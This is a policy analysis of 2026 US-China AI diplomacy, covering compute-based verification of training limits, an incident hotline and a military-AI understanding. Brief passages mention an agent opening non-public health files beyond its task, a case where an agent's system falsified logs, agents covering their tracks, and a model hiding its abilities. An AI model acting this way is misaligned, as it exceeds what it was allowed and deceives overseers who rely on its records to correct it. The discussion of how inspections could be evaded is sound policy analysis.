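The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in London in April had gone further than either ministry. They had already called for delaying the release of dangerous models, much as Amodei did, but without his demand for an American lead. Chinese companies do not seem to have followed the scientists. ChinaTalk's AI policy podcast, *ModelTalk*, discussed whether Chinese developers would slow down too, and its notes describe Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank".

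### Who would give up more

The two countries would also have to agree on what to limit. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If the two agreed to freeze their stocks of chips, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage. If they agreed instead on the same maximum size for any training run, China could catch up to that size and the American advantage would shrink. The United States therefore has reason to propose the freeze and China the maximum size, and each would reject the other's proposal.

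Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. This is nearly the reverse of the "chips for safety" exchange that the Biden administration rejected, because Washington would bargain with a threat, which it could withdraw and later renew, rather than a delivery of chips. The threat would also confirm the suspicion expressed in Global Times that American talk of safety is a form of containment.

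### How inspectors could find a large training run

Each of Amodei's four levels would require inspectors to check something different.

| Agreement | What inspectors would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Whether models refuse, and whether attackers can get round the refusal | Users can remove the safeguards from open models |
| Testing before release | Test records, and whether the company released the same model that it tested | The countries look for different dangers |
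| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much research AI systems do, and how fast models improve | Nobody has an agreed measure of either |
| Full pause | Whether anyone is still developing a frontier model | Small experiments resemble ordinary use |

A large training run is the easiest thing to find because it needs so much equipment. Researchers measure its size in arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer wants to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, using chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of their top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

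A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by that number gives about 145,000 chips. If each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 170,000 average American homes.

Because so few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could use production and sales records to estimate how many each country has, then ask where they are. The records would miss smuggled chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's. Even a small error could matter. If a country hypothetically owned two million advanced chips, a count that was 7% too low would miss 140,000, nearly enough for the whole training run.

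Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which satellites can detect. A 200-megawatt site also needs large power lines and cooling equipment, and electricity companies would have records of its power use. This evidence shows that a large facility exists but not what it is doing. A government could also hide the heat by building the site beside a steelworks or an aluminium smelter.

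Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, read records of their use, and repeat a random sample of the calculations to check what the owner said about them. They could also look at the connections between chips, because training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions can be split among small groups of chips. Companies would worry about their secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues thought verification was among the safer subjects for rivals to work on together.

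Hundreds of engineers, builders and suppliers would know about a site of this size, and one of them might become a whistleblower. Americans can speak out with some safety. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September over what he saw as the industry's disregard for the danger of extinction. A Chinese engineer who revealed a secret state project would probably go to prison, so whistleblowers would expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating.

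A developer could make the run harder to find by spreading it over 300 days, which would require only about 48,000 chips and 68 megawatts. But this would add 200 days, about as long as the whole gap between the two countries. Faster chips would help the developer more. With chips that are five times as fast and use twice the power, the original run would need only 29,000 chips and 81 megawatts.

### What such checks would miss

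Researchers try out ideas in much smaller experiments before a large training run. An experiment that uses a hundredth of the operations in the example would need about 1,450 chips and two megawatts for 100 days, and could easily share a building with ordinary business computing. A hundred such experiments would use as much computing power as the large run, without any of them crossing a limit on the size of a single run. This gap matters because automated research consists largely of running many experiments, and the July signatories feared automated research most.

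Better algorithms would also make the limit out of date. If improvements cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years the developer would need only a ninth as many operations, which would take about 16,000 chips and 22 megawatts. The two governments could lower the limit to match, but they would have to know about the improvements, and companies keep their best methods secret. If AI systems discover such methods faster than people do, the limit will go out of date faster.

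Developers can also distill an existing model or further train an open one, which takes far less computing power than training a new model from scratch. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers improve reasoning and agents, a model produces huge numbers of attempts and learns from those that succeed. Producing these attempts looks much like serving customers, so inspectors who watch the connections between chips would find it harder to tell training from ordinary use.

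Arms control had similar limits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei modelled his speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The objection is fair for outside observers. Inspectors inside the building could do better, at least with large runs, but neither group could directly measure how fast a company's AI systems were improving themselves.

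Limiting the pace of AI development would also require a way to measure it. On ModelTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". OpenAI offered a measure in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, by publishing how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and it asked other developers to do the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

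A company can publish its model's perplexity without revealing its methods. But perplexity depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on one and keep it out of their training data. It also doesn't capture what a model gains from later training, including most of the skills that make an agent dangerous. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much better at hacking.

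Proposals for a stricter agreement would also cover research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using safe existing systems. It would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. They treat verification as central because the countries do not trust each other. The limit on training could be verified mainly by monitoring chips and power, but verifying the limit on research would require knowing what scientists are working on, including those with only a few hundred chips.

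Embedded evaluators could come closest to that, since they would see a company's code and experiments. Amodei proposed them for American companies, where one government could settle disputes about access. Applying the idea to both countries would require Beijing to admit American evaluators to DeepSeek and Washington to admit Chinese evaluators to OpenAI. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and share their findings, which would protect company secrets but leave each government relying on people the other had chosen.

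## The 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI since the Geneva meeting of 2024, and the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks as part of their trade negotiations. By early December neither government appeared to have explained which incidents would call for a warning, who would receive it, or how quickly it would have to be sent.

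### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Xi was to visit Washington in the autumn. Geopolitechs reported after the visit that China had announced a new AI dialogue. Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve.

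The two governments were accusing each other of many things at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, and a memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Four months later, on 17 September, Bessent told Axios that he was willing to discuss risks that both countries faced and expected the talks to cover open-weight and closed-weight models, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. He also wanted to keep the two countries' AI systems from splitting apart. He made the offer just after the Trump administration had rejected the industry's calls to slow AI development.

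Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York that weekend, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. They planned to spend several hours discussing AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters, with a flexible agenda. Bessent focused on creating an incident channel and afterwards called the talks "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

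China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of trade consultations and said the two sides had also held "their first dialogue" on AI there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese state media had also called the 2024 Geneva meeting the first of a series, so Beijing seems to be treating the new talks as a fresh start.

### Two accounts of one agreement

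Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on the last night, and the Chinese government published its own list of eight points the next day. The table compares what they wrote about AI, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

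| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
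| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" or "SI" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two accounts matched much more closely than those of the Woodside summit or the Geneva talks. Both named the same subject and channel, and almost the same date.

Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump considered far more accurate. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying that the technology was still developing and that all parties could discuss the question further and seek consensus. Some reports, including *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), adopted the American term, but Chinese officials have continued to use the ordinary word for AI.

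The dispute over the term "SI" could matter if the governments ever write detailed rules. The term usually means systems far more capable than people, and under that meaning a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far. American officials plainly mean the AI systems that exist now. The Chinese term clearly refers to those systems, so a joint text would be clearer if it used that term.

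On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. He repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that Guo linked the dialogue to the "strategic stability" the presidents had agreed on in May. China therefore presents a private negotiation between two governments as part of its plan for global governance, although the United States has refused to support the UN's AI bodies.

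### Why trade officials run the talks

A vice-premier and a cabinet secretary have far more authority than the officials who led the talks in Geneva. They also had a working relationship before they took up AI, and they could add it to their regular trade consultations, whereas the Geneva talks had no regular meetings to build on.

A senior American official told Axios that it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, are mainly responsible for China policy. According to Guancha's summary of the Axios report, Bessent had also become one of the cabinet's more prominent voices on AI. He had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House, and companies regarded him as pragmatic.

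The arrangement also has drawbacks. The talks cover AI, tariffs and rare earths in a few hours, and the officials who know the other two subjects may know little about how a model behaves in a test. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV reported that on 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman gave a long list of agreed points on trade but only one sentence on AI, saying that He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first dialogue.

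Trade talks also involve bargaining, in which each side withholds something until the other makes a concession. A warning about a dangerous system is of little use if a government delays it to get a better deal on magnets. If AI remains under the trade mechanism, the two governments would benefit from agreeing to keep the channel open even if trade negotiations break down.

Beijing has its own reasons to like the arrangement. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on stability in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue led by Bessent gives Chinese officials another reason to meet with him, and he could help them with both goals.

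Chips do not seem to have been part of the AI talks so far. Neither government listed export controls among the results on AI, and the United States continued to change its controls without announcing any Chinese concession in return.

### The speech, the Shenzhen meeting and the November round

Bessent gave his fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

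The exchange on testing would go further than the incident channel, because it concerns what developers do before anything goes wrong. Officials could avoid most of the risk of revealing secrets if they discussed only when a developer should test a model and what it should test for. In September, Bessent also mentioned possible plans for responding to agents that nobody can control, and to criminals and terrorists gaining hacking and biological weapons skills.

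Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and reached an understanding on military AI. Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd's Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said again that whoever wins at AI wins. He had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Trump may see no contradiction, since an understanding with Xi gives no authority to an international body. He did not describe any rule that the two countries would adopt.

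The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed the date and that their teams had met several times, in person and online, to discuss the agenda and who would attend. The two governments were preparing the round within the trade mechanism.

It is unclear whether that round took place. Neither government seems to have announced a meeting or a result by early December. This is mild evidence of a delay, because China's commerce ministry usually reports such talks quickly. It described the September dialogue within a few days. It called the two countries' first farm trade talks, held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, "candid, in-depth, and constructive" the day after they ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But officials may have met on AI and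 agreed not to announce it, which would be reasonable if they had discussed real incidents.

Specialists had set a low standard for success. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Jake Sullivan had said there was no low-hanging fruit, and the outcome of the Geneva talks supports his view, since officials had that conversation there and did not meet again. Unlike in 2024, however, there are now incidents of this kind to discuss.

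### What the incident channel lacks

The 2026 agreement only commits the US and China to establish a channel. Berkowitz reported that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the comparison is too generous, because Washington and Moscow had a working line with people at each end and knew roughly what it was for.

The United States and China first have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that earlier talks had considered a system for notifying each other of incidents that reach the level of national security. That threshold could cover almost anything, given how broadly Beijing defines national security.

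American specialists suggested narrower tests to VOA. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both tests to some possible incidents.

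| Possible incident | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan's trigger: serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a foreign company's systems during a test and do little damage | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent opens non-public files on a foreign government's health portal | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes |
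| Criminals direct an open model to rob a foreign bank | Probably not, if people gave the orders | Yes, if the loss is large |
| A developer finds that an unreleased model has hidden its abilities | No | No |

Triolo's test would cover the known incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in. It would also produce many more warnings, because agents may often access systems they should not. Chan's test is easier to justify to busy officials, but it would trigger a warning only after harm had occurred, when the warning is less useful. A sensible compromise might be a quick, short notice for any unauthorised access to a government or essential service, and a fuller report if the access causes damage.

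Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Her description of accidents would include the hidden abilities in the last row, which neither of the other tests covers. These abilities might be the most important thing for another developer to know about, but governments would probably refuse to report them because that would reveal what a company's unreleased model can do.

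Sisson also thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The governments would therefore need rules for passing warnings up to their own leaders as well as to each other. After a deliberate attack, they would use the channel mainly to deny responsibility, and a government that had ordered the attack would lie.

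The public statements do not identify who would operate the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The United States could use CAISI. China's CnAISDA cannot demand information from companies, so Beijing would probably have to involve the Cyberspace Administration or a ministry. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so offices keeping normal hours would never be open at the same time.

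Bessent's "promptly" is the only public indication of how quickly the governments would notify each other. Cyber incidents can unfold in hours, and a government that has found an intruder in its network may start to retaliate before the other has finished checking the facts. The first notice therefore has to go out before the sender knows much. Both governments would need to accept that early notices will sometimes be wrong, and that a correction is not proof of bad faith.

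Triolo said both governments would first need systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, Washington can pass on only what an American company chooses to disclose or what others discover. The voluntary White House accord of September does not create such a system, and neither do China's binding rules, which deal mostly with content, data and fraud.

Even a company that reports everything has to know what happened. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case show that a developer's first account of an incident may repeat what its own system made up, so companies would have to keep records that their agents cannot alter.

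According to EconoTimes, Bessent said each side would warn about incidents involving "its models". This wording creates a separate problem because American companies can in principle see what an agent running on their own computers has done, but nobody can watch every copy of an open Chinese model. If someone in Brazil uses GLM-5.3 to build an agent that breaks into an American hospital, neither Z.ai nor Beijing will know. A channel that works as Bessent described would therefore carry mostly American warnings, and Congress might not tolerate that for long.

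### Working through the Australian case

The breach that Australia reported, by an OpenAI agent in a government health data portal, is a useful test case because it involves a company from one country, a government in another and no sign of hostile intent. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not cover Australia, so suppose the portal was Chinese. Suppose also that the agent opened non-public files on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

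On 18 June nobody had noticed the incident, so no channel could have carried a warning about it. Only the developer could have shortened this stage, by monitoring where its agents went and stopping them from going beyond the task. The two governments could agree to require such monitoring at home, but a common rule for developers is a much larger commitment than a telephone line.

The company discovered the breach in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened. The government heard 10 to 40 days later, 84 days after the breach, so at least half of the delay came before the company knew anything. If American law had given the company three days to tell Washington, and the agreement had given Washington one more day to tell Beijing, China would have heard after 48 to 78 days instead of 84. That would have been six to 36 days sooner, but still a very long delay.

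The company then has to know whom to tell. An American developer that had accidentally entered a Chinese government system would have strong reasons to call its lawyers first, since reporting the intrusion might mean admitting to a crime under Chinese law. A duty to report would work better with some protection, such as a promise that neither government would use an early report as evidence against the company. The Chinese government would find it hard to make that promise about intrusions into its own citizens' health records.

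Washington then has to decide whether the case is serious enough to report. It probably isn't by Chan's test, because nobody was hurt and nothing stopped working, but it is by Triolo's. Without an agreed threshold, an official has to choose between embarrassing an American company and keeping quiet, and may well take some weeks to decide.

If Washington does send a notice, Beijing needs to know which system the agent entered and when, which files it opened, whether copies exist, and whether the agent is still running. Beijing needs only enough detail about how the agent got in for its engineers to make the repair. The American company would want to withhold the rest, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

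If Chinese engineers had found the intrusion before the company did, they would have seen an American company's program reading government health files, and their superiors would probably have suspected espionage. A channel could do the most good in a case like this. Beijing could ask whether the agent was American and what it was doing, and Washington would have a fixed time to answer. The question would have to go to someone who could reach the company the same day, so the channel would need staff even when nobody had reported anything.

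Afterwards, China would want proof that the company had deleted the files and corrected the fault. It would almost certainly be unable to send inspectors to San Francisco. CAISI might check and report back, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe a US government agency.

A government also has to want to make the call. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it loses 2 points through embarrassment if it admits an incident, but 10 if it stays silent and is found out, because the other side then suspects an attack. Admitting the incident is better whenever the chance of discovery is above one in five. This suggests that governments will mostly report the incidents they expect the other side to notice. An agent that covers its tracks lowers the chance of discovery, so the channel may carry the fewest warnings about the most worrying systems.

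The two countries could make reporting more likely by agreeing that a prompt notice will not lead to sanctions or public accusations. Exchanging small, routine messages would also help, because a serious notice will seem less like a confession if the channel carries notices every month.

### The understanding on military AI

Bessent announced the main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

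These are different promises. If a general approves a week-long operation in which drones find and attack targets on their own, the operation satisfies Bessent's last version because a person was involved in launching it. It violates his first because the drones then make military decisions with nobody involved. Missile defences that fire automatically at incoming rockets would also violate the first version, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep them because a human may be too slow. The wording about major actions would probably allow both the drone operation and the missile defences.

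Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, found that the American government had not explained how much human involvement would be enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments would also have to decide which operations are major. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

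The agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Foreign Ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, Volný reported. Beijing has used such language since 2023 and could truthfully say that it agreed to nothing new. On the same trip, Trump and Xi made a joint statement with Vladimir Putin about nuclear risks, UN reform, energy and international courts.

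Both governments described the 2024 nuclear agreement between Biden and Xi in their own written accounts. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but the evidence for it is a description by one American official, Bessent. Xi may well have agreed to a general idea that Bessent later put into his own words.

The US and Chinese armed forces are not acting as if they had accepted a tight limit. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Human involvement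 would then have no effect on the decisions.

Liao also thought there were too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Unofficial talks have produced some, such as the crisis exercise between two fictional countries, and military officials already hold meetings where they could discuss them. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The governments do not seem to have asked either group to take up the understanding on AI.

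Beijing revealed after Xi's visit in September that the same officials are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents involving ships and aircraft. Progress has been slow, partly because US administration officials disagree with each other. If this memorandum takes so long between armed forces that have met regularly for years, an agreement on military AI would probably take longer.

### The chip rule of 16 November

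Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips. It also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries and limits Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. Bessent's department helped write these restrictions while he was preparing for safety talks with China.

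He told CNBC that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead", and that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. He also called Chinese models dangerous, claimed that AI-based attacks came from them, and said that keeping American laboratories at the frontier was the best defence. But the agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 ran on OpenAI's models.

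China objected the day after the rule. Guo said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security and called the measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. He also said they ran counter to the common understandings between the two countries. This last complaint is serious if Beijing thinks the September agreements included restraint on new controls, though neither side's published results on AI contain such a promise.

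Xi still met Trump two days later, just as he met Biden in 2023 soon after an earlier tightening of controls. But Beijing may offer less in talks held under such controls.

The rule may also have hurt China less than it would have a few years ago. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy from Nvidia under licence, while China built up its own industry. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed data-centre chips of that generation to China. The limits on rented computing power could slow Chinese developers more.

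The restriction on rented computing power could also make safety talks harder. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre there keeps records that inspectors might one day use to verify an agreement. If the company moves its work to Chinese chips at home, outsiders will know less about that work. American officials presumably think the delay to Chinese AI is worth the loss of information.

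### How much the relationship can carry

VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. The Shenzhen meeting has not contradicted his view, since it added only a broad, unwritten statement about military AI. The chip rule shows that neither government is slowing its competition for the sake of the talks.

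Sisson expected no breakthrough in November either, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Her view and McGuire's are compatible for now. They would diverge if the governments tried to agree on a threshold and on duties for their companies, because that would test whether the dialogue can produce any requirements for American or Chinese developers. Triolo's conditions give a practical way to judge progress, since a domestic reporting law in either country would be public.

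The nearest deadline is the end of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November, two days before the planned AI round, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20% on China. Beijing asked for a return to dialogue and reserved the right to respond. It had just extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January.

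Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense if both sides protect what they learn through it. Other channels have a mixed record. China cut off military talks for more than a year after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, when they might have been most useful. The AI channel may be easier to cut off, because it has no staff of its own and depends on officials whose main job is negotiating tariffs.

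Sky News Arabia reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Bessent and He Lifeng could use the meeting to publish a threshold, name an office on each side and set a time limit for replies. None of these steps would require either country to give up chips or models.
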